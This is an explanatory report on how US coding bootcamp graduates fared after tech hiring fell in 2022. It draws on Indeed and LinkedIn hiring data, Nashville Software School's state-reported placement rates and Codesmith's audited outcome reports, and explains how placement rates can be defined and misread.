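# How coding bootcamp graduates fared after the 2022 fall in tech hiring

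## Coding bootcamps and the hiring boom that ended in 2022

A coding bootcamp is a course of roughly three to nine months that prepares people, mostly career changers, for a first software job without a computing degree. The first opened in the United States in 2011, and the model later spread to Britain and elsewhere. During the hiring boom of 2020 to 2022, American employers wanted so many programmers that a few months of training often led to a job. Employers cut hiring sharply during 2022, and some students who had enrolled during the boom graduated into a much weaker labour market.

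It is hard to find out how bootcamp graduates fared. The job site Indeed counts advertisements for software jobs, LinkedIn tracks its members' moves between employers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York follows unemployment among young college graduates by field of study. These series describe the market that bootcamp graduates entered, but none of them has separate figures for those graduates. The main evidence on how they did comes from schools and a few public programmes, which each define outcomes differently.

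### What the courses teach, what they cost and who takes them

Miltner et al. (2026), in *Who's Coding?*, a study of UK bootcamps, say the courses typically last three to four months and aim to turn adults with little or no experience into employable software developers or data scientists. That is too short to cover most of a computing degree. Bootcamps concentrate on the practical skills a junior job requires, according to *Towards Understanding Barriers and Mitigation Strategies of Software Engineers* (2022), which also found wide differences in quality. Some schools offered ready help from instructors and from careers advisers with good industry contacts. Others taught outdated material with poorly vetted teachers, according to people who claimed to have studied or worked there.

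Hack Reactor, which opened in San Francisco in 2012, is a typical bootcamp. Its full-time beginner course lasts twelve weeks and centres on JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, along with databases and popular code libraries. Career Karma, a commercial service that matches students with schools, reviewed alumni LinkedIn profiles for its report on the 2023–24 market and found a similar mix across the industry. The languages graduates listed most often were CSS, which sets the look of a web page, then JavaScript, SQL (for querying databases), HTML and Python. These are mainly web development skills, and web development was one of the areas of software work where demand fell furthest.

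Tuition for a coding course averaged $13,274 in 2024, according to Career Karma, with full-time courses averaging $14,604 and part-time ones $12,116. Prices had barely moved in years. Alumni surveyed for Course Report's *2019 Coding Bootcamp Alumni Outcomes & Demographics Report* had paid an average of $13,728. Full-time students also gave up several months of wages.

Some schools used to share students' financial risk through income share agreements, under which a student pays the school a percentage of salary after finding work. A school whose graduates stay jobless therefore collects little. Career Karma found in its previous report that 23% of schools offered these agreements. By 2024 the share had fallen to 5%, after years of controversy over the agreements' terms. Only 3% of schools offered a refund to graduates who failed to find a job in the field. Most of the cost of a failed job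 search therefore fell on the student by the time the market was at its worst.

The typical student had a good deal to lose. Respondents to the 2019 survey were 31 years old on average, and about a third were women. In Course Report's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Alumni Outcomes & Demographics Report*, the typical attendee had seven years of work experience and at least a bachelor's degree, and had never worked as a programmer. Built In's *By the numbers* summarises a 2015 survey in which 79% of 665 alumni already held a degree. That share was declining slightly by 2020.

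Because so many students already had a degree and an earlier career, most could find some kind of work regardless of the software job market. A school that reports only how many of its graduates are employed therefore gives very little information. The useful figure is how many hold an in-field job, meaning one that uses the skills the course taught.

### Why employers hired the graduates

Few employers have explained why they hired from bootcamps, but the shortage of programmers was probably the main reason. US tech job postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, according to *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), a study by Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. No other industry hired in such a frenzy, according to *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. Hollingsworth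 and Forster (2026) report in the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that computing students were getting job offers without applying.

When degree holders are that scarce, someone who can already build a working web page is a reasonable risk at a junior salary. But senior developers at the time were baffled by new colleagues who had spent eight weeks learning React, a library for building web interfaces, and got jobs paying $80,000 or more, as Lane Wagner, who co-founded a company that sells programming courses, recalls in Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*.

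Some employers also wanted a more diverse staff. Julie Ray of the polling company Gallup, writing about graduates of the bootcamp provider 2U, quotes an employer who wanted engineers who resembled the patients the firm served. Bootcamps could help with this, since more than a third of their students in the 2015 survey were women, compared with about 14% of undergraduates majoring in computer science. Career Karma lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the leading employers of alumni, along with several bootcamps that had hired their own graduates or one another's, often as instructors.

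For a while, graduates' results looked good. Liz Eggleston of Course Report, a directory of bootcamps, gathered 3,043 responses from graduates of 101 schools in 2020. Of these, 79% said they had at some point held a job that required their new skills, and the average starting salary was $69,079. The survey was voluntary, and graduates who had done poorly may well have been less likely to respond. The 79% also includes anyone who got such a job but later lost it, even after only a month.

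*The job market for new grads* (Gergely, 2023) reports that junior engineers were struggling to find entry-level positions in 2021, even at the height of the boom, and contrasts their difficulties with the record of Launch School. Launch School takes up to two years where a bootcamp takes months, and its founder, Chris Lee, calls it a rejection of the bootcamp idea. Among its 2021 graduates, 67% had software engineering jobs within eight weeks. In 2022 the figure was 74%, rising to nearly all after six months. By February 2023, Lee's current job hunters were getting fewer interviews and lower offers, and he expected both salaries and the length of the search to be 15–20% worse that year. Twelve-week bootcamps had even more reason than Launch School to prepare their students for a harder market.

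### Postings and hires since 2020

Indeed's postings index measures job advertisements relative to their level on 1 February 2020, which is set at 100. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*, researchers take a seven-day trailing average and then adjust each occupation's series separately for seasonal swings. They adopted a new seasonal adjustment method in November 2024 and revised the older numbers to match, so a figure in a 2023 article may differ slightly from today's figure for the same date.

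Indeed's index of software development job postings peaked at 233.8 in early 2022, fell to 61.1 on 17 May 2025 and averaged 79.4 in October 2026. These figures come from Boot.dev's chart of the Indeed data. Its author says that a strong developer market is good for his business, so the figures are worth checking, and they are consistent with other published readings. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the series as FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, and its values for the winter and spring of 2025–26 fall between the May 2025 low and the October 2026 average. Indeed Hiring Lab's own figure for June 2026, 27.5% below the 2020 baseline, also falls within that range.

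| Date | Software postings index (1 February 2020 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, peak | 233.8 | Boot.dev |
| 17 May 2025, low | 61.1 | Boot.dev |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 | FRED |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 2026 | 72.5 | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| October 2026, average | 79.4 | Boot.dev |

Software job advertisements fell 74% from their peak to their low. The fall is so large partly because it is measured from early 2022, when the market was unusually strong. In October 2026, software advertisements were about a fifth below their February 2020 level, while advertisements for all occupations were 3.9% above theirs. Economists still disagree about the causes.

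The overall software index probably understates the fall in demand for bootcamp graduates, because most of the courses taught web development. Indeed Hiring Lab's breakdown by job title shows that in early 2025 advertisements for software engineers were 49% below their early-2020 level, while those for web developers were down by more than 60%. Advertisements for several kinds of specialist, such as Android and Java developers, were also down by more than 60%.

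The recovery since May 2025 has also largely benefited people other than bootcamp graduates. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. The index rose by about eleven points over that year, and jobs below senior level account for three of those points on a rough calculation.

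These data count job advertisements, which are an imperfect measure of hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab notes in its data FAQ that an employer can use one posting to fill several openings, leave it up after filling the job, or hire without advertising. Indeed removes duplicate postings for the convenience of job seekers, not to get an exact count of vacancies. A firm that keeps replacing people who leave will also advertise steadily without growing. Beginners should be especially cautious about these data because many of the advertisements ask for experience, and employers have tightened those requirements since the boom.

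LinkedIn's data come closer to counting hires. Its economists count members who report a new employer in the month they start, and scale the resulting rate so that the 2016 average is 1.0. In late 2021 the rate for software engineers was about twice that average. LinkedIn's February 2026 report on American software engineers, whose figures Boot.dev reproduces, puts the rate for all software engineers at 0.93 in December 2025, almost the same as the 0.94 for all jobs in the country. The rate for entry-level software engineers was 0.78.

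The gap between the 0.93 and the postings index for the same month, about 67, means little because the two measures have different base periods and one tracks hiring while the other tracks advertising. Comparisons within LinkedIn's data are safer. Entry-level hiring (hiring into jobs meant for people with little or no experience in the occupation) was 22% below its 2016 average when hiring of software engineers in general was 7% below. The general figure includes beginners, so experienced engineers were presumably doing somewhat better than it suggests. LinkedIn's data depends on members keeping their profiles up to date, and the beginners it covers may have a computing degree, a bootcamp certificate or neither.

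### More applicants for the jobs that remained

Bootcamps went on producing graduates as the openings disappeared. Career Karma counted 58,756 in 2022 and 65,909 in 2023, a rise of 12%, and another 34,588 in the first half of 2024, even though some schools had already closed. Part of this is delay, since people who finished in early 2023 had often signed up before the market turned. Delay cannot account for the first half of 2024. Those students mostly enrolled after a year or more of bad news about tech jobs. (The counts rest on LinkedIn profiles of alumni from 128 schools, and so miss anyone who left the course off their profile.)

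Universities added far more people than the bootcamps did. According to Hollingsworth and Forster, the number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled over a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. They do not define "recent", so the total may well cover several graduating years and is not directly comparable with the bootcamps' yearly output. Still, bootcamp graduates faced much more competition from people with computing degrees in 2024 than a decade earlier, and employers no longer had the same reason to consider applicants without one.

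Many of those rivals were themselves out of work. The Associated Press analysis of September 2026 put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. *The CS Degree Isn’t Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is* (Jenney, 2026) quotes a New York Fed figure of 6.1% for computer science alone. Jenney runs a training programme in AI engineering and is more optimistic about the market than most. Graduates in philosophy and art history now have higher employment rates, a widely noted comparison that can mislead. In *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute, which researches education and work, calls the belief that computing graduates are doomed "very much exaggerated". His institute's preliminary analysis found that they fare better than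 graduates in most other subjects. Both findings can be true if computing graduates take longer to find any job but end up in better ones, though neither source settles the matter.

The number of applications also reflects the competition for jobs. Students in the class of 2026 had sent 23 applications for each full-time job, compared with 11 for the class of 2023, according to Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026). Those figures cover students of all subjects. In software, applicants also had to compete with laid-off engineers. By February 2023, Gergely was already seeing people on the market whose experience had previously made them hard to find.

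The fall in tech hiring also affected graduates of the best universities. In 2022 five technology companies hired about half of the new computer science graduates of Carnegie Mellon University who went straight into work. By 2025 the share going to the biggest employers had dropped below 32%, according to the Post's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, while the number of different employers hiring from the school, at all degree levels, rose from 267 to 367. Typical pay for the Carnegie Mellon graduates was about the same as in 2022 after inflation. The change may have been harder on bootcamp graduates, because graduates who would once have gone to Google or Meta were now applying to smaller firms and companies outside technology, where bootcamp graduates might otherwise have had a chance.

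Competition from new computer science graduates should ease somewhat, but gradually. Enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen by 8.4% by spring 2026, but the larger classes that enrolled earlier have yet to graduate.

### Displacement and the placement rate

Workers are displaced when a job disappears or when a job that would otherwise have existed never opens. Bootcamp graduates mostly face the second kind of displacement, since few of them have a programming job to lose. National figures fit this pattern. According to official statistics cited by Indeed Hiring Lab, the number of Americans working in computer and mathematical occupations fell 2% in 2024 but was still 19% above its 2019 level. People already in the field largely stayed, while newcomers struggled to get in. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute likewise suspects that weak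 hiring is the biggest part of the trouble facing young college graduates in general.

Suppose a firm hires one junior developer in 2024, as it did in 2021, but picks one of the many new computer science graduates. The bootcamp graduate who came second is out of work, but the definition doesn't count this as displacement because the job still exists. It would count if the firm had cancelled the post. The school's results would be the same either way, so a fall in them is good evidence that graduates are doing worse but poor evidence of why.

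Schools usually report those results as a placement rate, the share of a defined group of graduates who hold a qualifying job by a set date. Schools can define each part of that measure differently. *Understanding Bootcamp Outcomes in 2024*, an essay by the American bootcamp Turing, gives an example in which a school could calculate a rate of 71% for one pool of graduates. The school could lower the rate to 65% by leaving out some forms of employment, or raise it to 85% by counting more forms or classing more people as not looking for work.

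Two schools could report different job placement rates for the same graduates, depending on how they count. Suppose that in a hypothetical class of 100, 71 graduates have paid work in the field. A strict school excludes six of them who are interns or on short contracts, and reports 65%. A lenient school counts all 71 and decides that 16 of the other graduates were not really looking for work. It then divides 71 by 84 and advertises 85%.

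Schools can fairly exclude some graduates from their results. Turing's analysis removed nine, for reasons including illness, family situations and further study. But the essay raises the case of someone who looks for a tech job for three months, finds nothing and enrols in a master's degree. Readers will disagree about whether to count that person as a student or as a failure of the course. More people make that choice when jobs are scarce, so excluding them will inflate a school's results most in the worst years for hiring.

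A placement rate depends heavily on its deadline for finding a job. In Course Report's 2019 survey, 20% of graduates had accepted a job before the course ended, 45% had within 30 days of finishing, 72% within 90 days and 84% within 120 days. In 2024 Turing was telling its students to prepare for a search of three to six months. When searches take that long, a 90-day placement rate can fall sharply even though many of the same graduates find work later, and a school can report a smaller drop by extending the deadline.

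Schools also have to find out which graduates have jobs, and errors here can raise or lower the reported rate. Graduates with good news may be more willing to answer a survey, which raises the rate. But some employed graduates never respond, and a school that counts all non-respondents as jobless will understate its results. Turing worked mainly from LinkedIn profiles, then checked the odd cases against old surveys and by messaging people. It advises prospective students to ignore small differences and ask whether most graduates get paid work in the field. It suggests that a school above 60% is probably doing a good job and that one below 40% likely has a serious problem. This is sensible advice, but even this rough test works only if schools are honest about which graduates they count. A school with 50 of its 100 graduates in work can clear the 60% mark by excluding 17 of the others.

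The Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) sets a common standard for bootcamps' outcome reports so that readers can compare schools. According to Turing, fewer than five schools still reported under it by the end of 2024. Turing had let its own reporting slip and doubted that one set of definitions could suit programmes with such different students.

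## Nashville Software School: placements from 91% to 48% in two years

Nashville Software School is a non-profit in Tennessee that opened in 2012 and has taught entirely online since the pandemic. Its placement rates are an unusually useful record of the downturn because the state defines the measure, so the school cannot change the definition in a bad year. Of the students who graduated between July 2021 and June 2022, 91.3% had an in-field job by the following October. The rate fell to 68% for the next year's graduates and 48% for the year after that, according to the school's *Community Impact Report 2024*.

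The 91.3% placement rate was close to normal for the school. Its full-time web development course had a rate of 94% in 2018–19, according to Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2021*. The rate fell to 70% in 2019–20, when the pandemic froze hiring, but the school expected about 89% for the following year's graduates. Most of the damage from that freeze lasted about a year, while the slump that began in 2022 has gone on much longer.

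### Web development and data courses

The combined placement rate covers software and data graduates, whose prospects differed. Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2023* lists 441 graduates for calendar year 2023, of whom 308 had taken web development or software engineering and 133 had taken data analytics or data science. The school's founder, John Wark, writes in *Monthly Job Postings* (2025) that the data graduates of 2022–23 found jobs at the same rate as those of the boom year. Software graduates must therefore account for most of the first year's drop, and their rate must have fallen by more than the combined rate.

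Wark suggests two reasons. In 2022 the Nashville area had nearly twice as many data analysts as software developers. An earlier career may also help more in data work. A new analyst with several years in health care can appeal to a health-care company despite having little technical experience.

By 2025, data graduates were struggling to find work too. Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2025* gives placement rates of 48.8% for data analytics and 36.4% for web development among students who finished between July 2024 and June 2025. The school published no combined rate, but it would be below the previous year's 48% unless nearly everyone had studied data analytics.

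### How Tennessee counts placements

The Tennessee Higher Education Commission regulates the school and collects its results once a year. The commission's *Rules & Regulations of the State of Tennessee* requires schools to submit a record for each student by 15 October, or the next business day, covering the twelve months that ended on 30 June. Schools must also keep evidence of each placement for officials to check, though a staff member's written record can be enough. A school whose in-field rate is below 70% has to explain why and show that poor teaching is not the reason. Nashville's combined rate first fell below 70% with the graduates of 2022–23.

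The placement rate counts full-time, part-time and contract jobs but not volunteer work, as Wark explains in *Student Outcomes* (2025). The test for an in-field job is fairly generous. The school asks graduates whether the skills they learned helped them get the job, and very few say no. Graduates who run out of money and return to their old careers count as not placed, so the school cannot raise its rate by deciding that they have stopped looking. The rate excludes people who went on to further study or full-time military service, or who had health or family problems. The 48% for 2023–24 represents 164 placed graduates, which implies that the state counted about 340 in all.

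All graduates face the same October deadline, whenever they finished. The school says that its May and June graduates have only 90 to 120 days to search for work. Someone who finished on 30 June 2024 had 107 days, while someone who finished on 1 July 2023 had more than fifteen months. Some of the 180 or so people without a placement in October 2024 have surely found jobs since, but the state never updates the rate and does not let the school publish any other placement figure, so the school cannot officially report how many.

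### What longer searches do to the rate

A simple model gives an idea of how far longer searches alone can lower a rate with a fixed deadline. Suppose that students graduate at an even pace through the year, that the count takes place on 15 October, and that everyone still looking has the same chance of getting a job each month, however long they have been at it. On the day of the count, the newest graduates have been searching for 3.5 months and the oldest for 15.5. If *h* is the monthly rate of hiring, the share of graduates still looking after *t* months is e^(−*ht*). Averaging over the whole year's graduates gives:

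placement rate = 1 − (e^(−3.5*h*) − e^(−15.5*h*)) ÷ 12*h*

The median search, the time it takes half of a class to find work, is 0.693 ÷ *h*. Each published rate implies a value of *h*, and therefore a median.

| Graduates | Placement rate | Implied monthly chance of a job | Implied median search | Share of 30 June graduates in work by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, all courses | 91.3% | 27% | 2.2 months | 67% |
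| 2022–23, all courses | 68% | 12% | 5.3 months | 37% |
| 2023–24, all courses | 48% | 7% | 9.6 months | 22% |
| 2024–25, data analytics | 48.8% | 7% | 9.4 months | 23% |
| 2024–25, web development | 36.4% | 5% | 14.1 months | 16% |

The school is right that the deadline makes a slow market look worse. In the model everyone finds a job eventually, yet 52% of the 2023–24 graduates are still without one when the state counts them. But the same deadline applied in the boom year, when it lowered the placement rate only slightly. Even assuming that nobody gives up, the median search more than quadrupled in two years. A career changer who has budgeted for a two-month search may not be able to pay rent during a nine-month one.

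A third of the 2023–24 graduates finished between late April and the end of June, compared with less than a fifth if graduations had been spread evenly over the year. These late finishers had little time to find a job before the count, and allowing for them lowers the implied median for that year from 9.6 months to about 8.6. The monthly chance of finding a job is also unlikely to be constant, since employers tend to pick the strongest candidates first and skills fade during a long search.

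The assumption that everyone is eventually placed matters more. Wark (2024) wrote in *Nashville Software School Announces Protect The Tech Talent Pipeline Initiative* that job seekers in the region, including the school's graduates, were giving up their searches every month out of frustration and the need to support their families, but he gave no number. If 30% of the 2023–24 graduates gave up as soon as they finished, the rest would have needed a median search of only about 5.2 months to produce the same 48%, and that median is roughly the same as the year before. The drop from 68% to 48% could therefore mean that searches became much slower, or that they took about as long as before and many more people quit. The published rate is the same either way, so readers can't tell from it whether most of the missing graduates had software jobs a year later or never got them.

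### Competition from laid-off engineers

Besides the shortage of openings, the school's main explanation is that its graduates had to compete with experienced workers. Technology companies began laying off staff in large numbers in the second half of 2022. According to Wark (2025), in *Reasons for Optimism*, employers then hired unemployed senior and mid-level workers for jobs that require less experience. If so, some junior jobs still existed, but bootcamp graduates had little chance of getting them.

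The school supports this with a chart of job advertisements from Lightcast, a labour-market data company, for the kinds of job its graduates usually take. Advertisements in Nashville closely followed the national trend, which makes a purely local cause unlikely. They began falling in mid-2022, much as Indeed's national index did, and reached their low in December 2023. In the first half of 2024 they were still below their pandemic low.

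That chart covers openings, not applicants, so it cannot show who got the jobs. With so few openings, the school's placement rate would have fallen even if no experienced engineers had applied. The chart also omits some of the openings that mattered most to these graduates. A few employers used to run internal apprenticeships, the largest with several dozen places, and advertised few or none of them publicly.

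Wark later separated the advertisements by experience level. Software advertisements overall rose slowly after December 2023, but those requiring no more than two years' experience stayed roughly flat. Much of the problem was that employers were advertising few junior jobs. A third of advertisements specified no level of experience. The school's graduates sometimes get these jobs, but competition from laid-off engineers probably hurt them most here, because nothing in the advertisement would discourage an experienced applicant.

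Nashville employers posted steadily more software jobs from the spring of 2024, while national postings were fairly flat in the first half of 2025. Yet Wark reported in July 2025 that the local data showed no sign of a junior recovery, and the web developers who graduated that year had the worst placement rate in the table. This suggests that placements depended on more than the number of local openings. Experienced people may have been taking the new jobs, or employers may have lost interest in training beginners, but the postings data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

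The data courses partly support the school's account. Wark had heard of fewer layoffs among data workers, advertisements for junior data analysts began to recover in 2024, and data graduates have done better than web developers. But the school also predicted that junior hiring would pick up once employers had absorbed the laid-off engineers. By the end of 2025, three years after the big layoffs began, postings for experienced developers were recovering but those for juniors were still low. The school had also broadened its explanation by then, and its 2025 report lists employers' worries about the economy, a lack of vacancies because workers are staying in their jobs, and uncertainty over AI.

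The graduates were also competing with one another. In 2022 the school had launched a software engineering course with Amazon, and the first class finished in February 2023, just as Amazon was freezing its hiring of software engineers. Wark calls this "bad luck" and says it committed the school to a large increase in software graduates "at exactly the wrong time". The school had 441 graduates in 2023, the most in its history. Those who did not find work that year were still looking when the next classes finished. A 2023 graduate who got a junior job in late 2024 left one fewer for the newer graduates, and the placement did not count towards any year's rate.

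### Fewer students and more help for job seekers

The school responded by training fewer people. On 15 February 2024 it postponed new enrolment in the software engineering course until at least 2025 and recommended its web development courses to applicants as "a proven alternative" (Nashville Software School, 2024). Six days later it announced that it would also drop two of that year's full-time web development classes (*Adjusting Web Development Cohort Offerings For Demand*, 2024). Those two classes would have had about 50 students in total, and the school had once expected 75 to 100 in the engineering course. For 2025 the school dropped two more web development classes and capped the size of the rest. It used the previous year's placements to estimate how many graduates local employers could hire.

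These cuts took effect slowly because courses last six to twelve months and the school had already filled many classes. It had 442 graduates in 2023 by its latest count, then 345 in 2024 and 239 in 2025. The school says it chose to shrink to protect its graduates from a crowded market, but that only partly explains the later figures, since by 2025 applications had fallen below even the reduced targets. Although fewer web developers finished, a smaller share of them found work, so the number placed must have fallen faster than the number trained.

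In 2024, 303 graduates looking for their first tech job attended at least one of the school's workshops or support sessions, and 95 took a further course for free. That is nearly as many people as graduated that year. From 2025, two grants paid for a wider programme of free classes, open to laid-off tech workers and people with computing degrees as well as the school's own graduates. Its short courses drew 194 students in the first year, and another 40 enrolled in a free data engineering bootcamp. The number of job seekers attending support sessions fell to 177 in 2025. Presumably some of the others had found work and some had given up.

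### Income gains and deferred tuition

Graduates who started their first tech job in 2024 generally earned more than before, with an income gain of 32% across all courses. That figure excludes graduates who were still searching or had gone back to other work, and those whose income at enrolment the school didn't know. The school had begun collecting incomes only in the second half of 2022. If the 52% without a placement returned to their old pay, the average gain for the whole class would be about 15%, before subtracting tuition and the wages students lost while training.

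The 32% is also hard to reconcile with the larger gains in 2023 and 2025. Among the 66 graduates of 2023 with both figures on record, the median for web developers rose from $42,380 to $68,442, a gain of 61.5%. In 2025 software graduates had a median increase of $27,040 and a median starting salary of $65,000, which suggests a gain of roughly 70%. Small samples or a change of method may explain the low figure for 2024. The median starting salary was already $65,000 for the graduates of 2021–22, according to Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2022*, so the few who found jobs in 2025 earned about the same as those earlier graduates, before inflation.

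The school bore some of the cost of a failed job search. Under its Opportunity Tuition plan, students pay a small part of the fee at the start and owe the rest only if they graduate and get a tech job. Nashville Software School's *Nashville Opportunity Tuition* (2017) gives the original terms as $1,500 at the start and $8,000 deferred, which the school wrote off if a diligent search failed. Unlike payments under an income share agreement, the debt is a fixed sum. By 2024 the full-time web development course cost $13,125, and the school aimed to give at least 12 of the 25 seats in each class to students on the plan. About 41% of its students had deferred tuition that year.

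Deferral protected students in the downturn far better than an ordinary loan would have, but it left the school short of money as applications fell. Staff took temporary pay cuts in 2023. In August 2026, after a year without full-time classes, Nashville Software School (2026) asked the community for "significant financial support" to get through the slump in junior hiring. It scheduled its next full-time software course for 11 January 2027.

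## Codesmith: what the audited reports of a selective bootcamp show

Codesmith is an American coding school that teaches mostly online and expects applicants to know some programming before they start. Its main course takes 13 weeks full-time or 38 weeks part-time, according to Course Report's directory entry *Codesmith*. The school reports its results under CIRR's common standard, and for its 2022 graduates it gave placement rates at several deadlines. Those rates help show how many of the graduates without a job found one later, which Nashville's single October count does not show.

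Codesmith's placement rate also fell. Twelve months after graduation, 81.0% of its full-time 2022 graduates had an in-field job, compared with 70.1% of its full-time 2023 graduates, a fall of about 11 percentage points. The school also reported a rate of 70.1% for the 2022 class, but that was 180 days after graduation, so it is not comparable with the 2023 figure.

### Placement after six months and after a year

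The full-time figures for 2022 come from Codesmith's CIRR report on 732 graduates. Codesmith's *Outsized Opportunities, CIRR and Other Stats That Matter* adds results for 104 part-time graduates, and its *Against the Odds* (2025) gives twelve-month rates for the class of 2023. CIRR reports on earlier graduates stopped at 180 days, and the school's summaries of those reports combine the full-time and part-time courses.

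| Graduates | Course | In-field job within 180 days | In-field job within 360 days | Median starting base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | Both | about 85% | not tracked | $124,000–$125,000 |
| July–December 2021 | Both | 82.8% | not tracked | about $133,000 |
| 2022 | Full-time | 70.1% | 81.0% | $120,000 |
| 2022 | Part-time | 68.6% | 80.2% | $120,000 |
| 2023 | Full-time | about 43% (Novati's figure, both courses) | 70.1% | $110,000 |
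| 2023 | Part-time | no separate figure | 60.0% | $120,000 |

Pay in the 2021 rows is for jobs found within 180 days, and in the later rows for jobs found within 360.

The six-month rate fell only slightly at first. Codesmith reported about 85% for graduates of early 2021, an average of 82.8% in its summary for the second half of that year, and an average of 80.1% for January to June 2022. The rate for all of 2022 was about 70%, so if similar numbers graduated in each half of the year, only about 60% of those who finished between July and December had an in-field job six months later. They were looking for work just as technology companies began large layoffs.

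Codesmith's 2025 article leaves out the six-month rate for 2023 graduates. Michael Novati, citing the CIRR report, puts it at about 43% in *#outcomes*, a collection of his Reddit posts. Novati is a persistent critic of the school, and his own company coaches engineers for job interviews. He does not say which course the figure covers, but seven-eighths of the 2022 graduates had studied full-time, so the full-time rate is probably close to 43%.

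A second series comes from the six-month results that Codesmith files with California's regulator, as the school's *Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education (BPPE) Information* explains. Novati gives the rates as 90% for 2021, 70% for 2022 and 42% for 2023. His readings call for some caution, because he first announced the 2023 rate as 29% in *Full Archive*. The 42% and 43% figures are close, but both are based on the school's own records, so neither independently confirms the other. Codesmith's *School Performance Fact Sheet* shows that 152 of 202 graduates of 2020, or 75%, had in-field jobs by the state's definition. If Novati's later figure is right, the class of 2023 did far worse than the class of 2020, which graduated in the first year of the pandemic.

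Almost half of the full-time 2023 graduates who had no in-field job after 180 days got one in the next six months, compared with just over a third of those in the class of 2022. The 2023 figure assumes that the full-time placement rate at six months was 43%. The gap between the two classes therefore shrank from about 27 percentage points at six months to 11 at twelve, which suggests that more than half of the early shortfall came from graduates taking longer to find work. The 2023 share may have been higher partly because a weak market leaves more strong candidates still searching after six months.

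Some of the late jobs were less secure, however. CIRR counts internships, short contracts, freelance work and starting a company as in-field employment, and those categories made up 3.6 points of the twelve-month rate for 2022. In *The Story of Codesmith*, a long defence of the school, Lofgren puts the next class's full-time employment rate at 62%, which leaves about 8 points for the other categories. The full-time rate therefore fell by about 15 points, from 77.4% to 62%.

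The searches could be gruelling. Mateo Lopez-Castillo, whom Codesmith presents as a success story from that class, had already attended another bootcamp. He sent more than 1,000 applications over a year before Meta gave him a one-year contract that could lead to a permanent job.

For later graduates, the school has published the number of job offers but no placement rate. Codesmith's *Outcomes that transform lives* lists 102 offers between August 2024 and January 2025, at an average salary of $110,000. Graduates accepted about 500 offers in all of 2023. The school was also shrinking, so applicants can't tell from the drop in offers whether their chances had become worse.

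### Starting pay

The median base salary for graduates of the full-time program fell from $120,000 for the class of 2022 to $110,000 for the class of 2023, not adjusted for inflation. The part-time median stayed at $120,000. Many part-time students already work in related technical jobs or have more experience, according to Codesmith, and this may have protected their pay.

Graduates who found work late generally earned less. Among full-time graduates of 2022 who reported a salary, 12.6% of those hired within 90 days earned less than $100,000, compared with 21.3% of all those hired within 360 days. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about 60 graduates who reported a salary were hired between day 180 and day 360, and that nearly half of them earned less than $100,000. Employers may have hired the stronger candidates first, or graduates who were running out of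 money may have accepted lower offers.

Codesmith favours the second explanation. Codesmith's *Early Look* compares first jobs that graduates accepted in 2023 with those accepted in 2022:

| Measure | 2022 offers | 2023 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to accepted offer | 96.5 | 126 |
| Days to offer, 75th percentile | 158 | 196.5 |
| Median interviews before accepting | 23 | 15 |
| Base salary, 25th percentile | $114,500 | $91,000 |
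| Median base salary | $130,000 | $114,700 |

Pay fell most for the lowest-paid quarter of graduates, by 20% at the 25th percentile compared with 12% at the median. Graduates also had fewer interviews. The school thinks this was probably because they got fewer invitations and felt pressure to take the first offer. That explanation fits the longer searches and lower pay, although graduates may instead have performed better in each interview.

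These figures are unaudited and group people by the date of their offer, so they can't be compared directly with the results by graduating class. They also omit everyone who was still looking. If only 43% of the 2023 graduates had a job after six months, the median search for the whole class was longer than 180 days, well above the 126 days the school reported for those who found jobs.

According to the same article, "quick apply" buttons accounted for 77% of applications but only 17% of offers. The other applications were about sixteen times as likely to lead to an offer. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of slower methods, because it includes cases in which the employer made contact first.

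### What the auditors check

CIRR requires schools to record, before the course starts, whether each student intends to look for a job, and then to follow every student. CIRR's *Make data-driven education decisions* says outside auditors review student counts, salaries and types of employment every year.

In an April 2023 FAQ, Codesmith described how it collects data on graduates' jobs. Graduates who accept an offer fill in a form about the job. Staff email and text the others, and a senior member of the hiring team makes a final attempt. If nobody answers, CIRR lets the school count a full-time job listed on the graduate's LinkedIn profile, as long as the employer is genuine. Graduates whom the school cannot trace count as not having found work. An accountancy firm, Banks, Finley, White & Co., then audits the report.

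This kind of audit should catch arithmetic errors and graduates missing from the count, but it is less likely to catch someone who exaggerates a salary. In *Codesmith posted an "Early Look" into 2023 outcomes w/ 2022 comparisons*, Novati says that, as he understands it, the auditors ask a random sample of graduates to confirm what they told the school, but do not establish whether the salaries are true.

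Codesmith relied much more on LinkedIn for the class of 2023. It says 55.8% of full-time graduates and 46.9% of part-time graduates reported their roles and salaries directly, and it used LinkedIn for the rest where it could. If 55.8% is a share of all full-time graduates, LinkedIn accounts for about 14 points of the 70.1% placement rate. But the figure in CIRR's template is the share of *employed* graduates who reported a salary, and if Codesmith was using that measure, LinkedIn accounts for about 31 points. Novati's account of the report fits the second reading better. The equivalent share for 2022 was 87.8%.

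LinkedIn profiles are reasonable evidence that someone has a job, but they do not give salaries, so the missing reports weaken the pay figures most. The effect on the 2022 median is small. It would still be about $120,000 if every employed graduate who withheld a salary earned less than all those who reported one, and under $130,000 if they all earned more. For 2023, 44.2% of salaries are missing, so by the same test the true median could lie anywhere between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the reported salaries. The $110,000 figure for 2023 may well be about right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 2022 figure.

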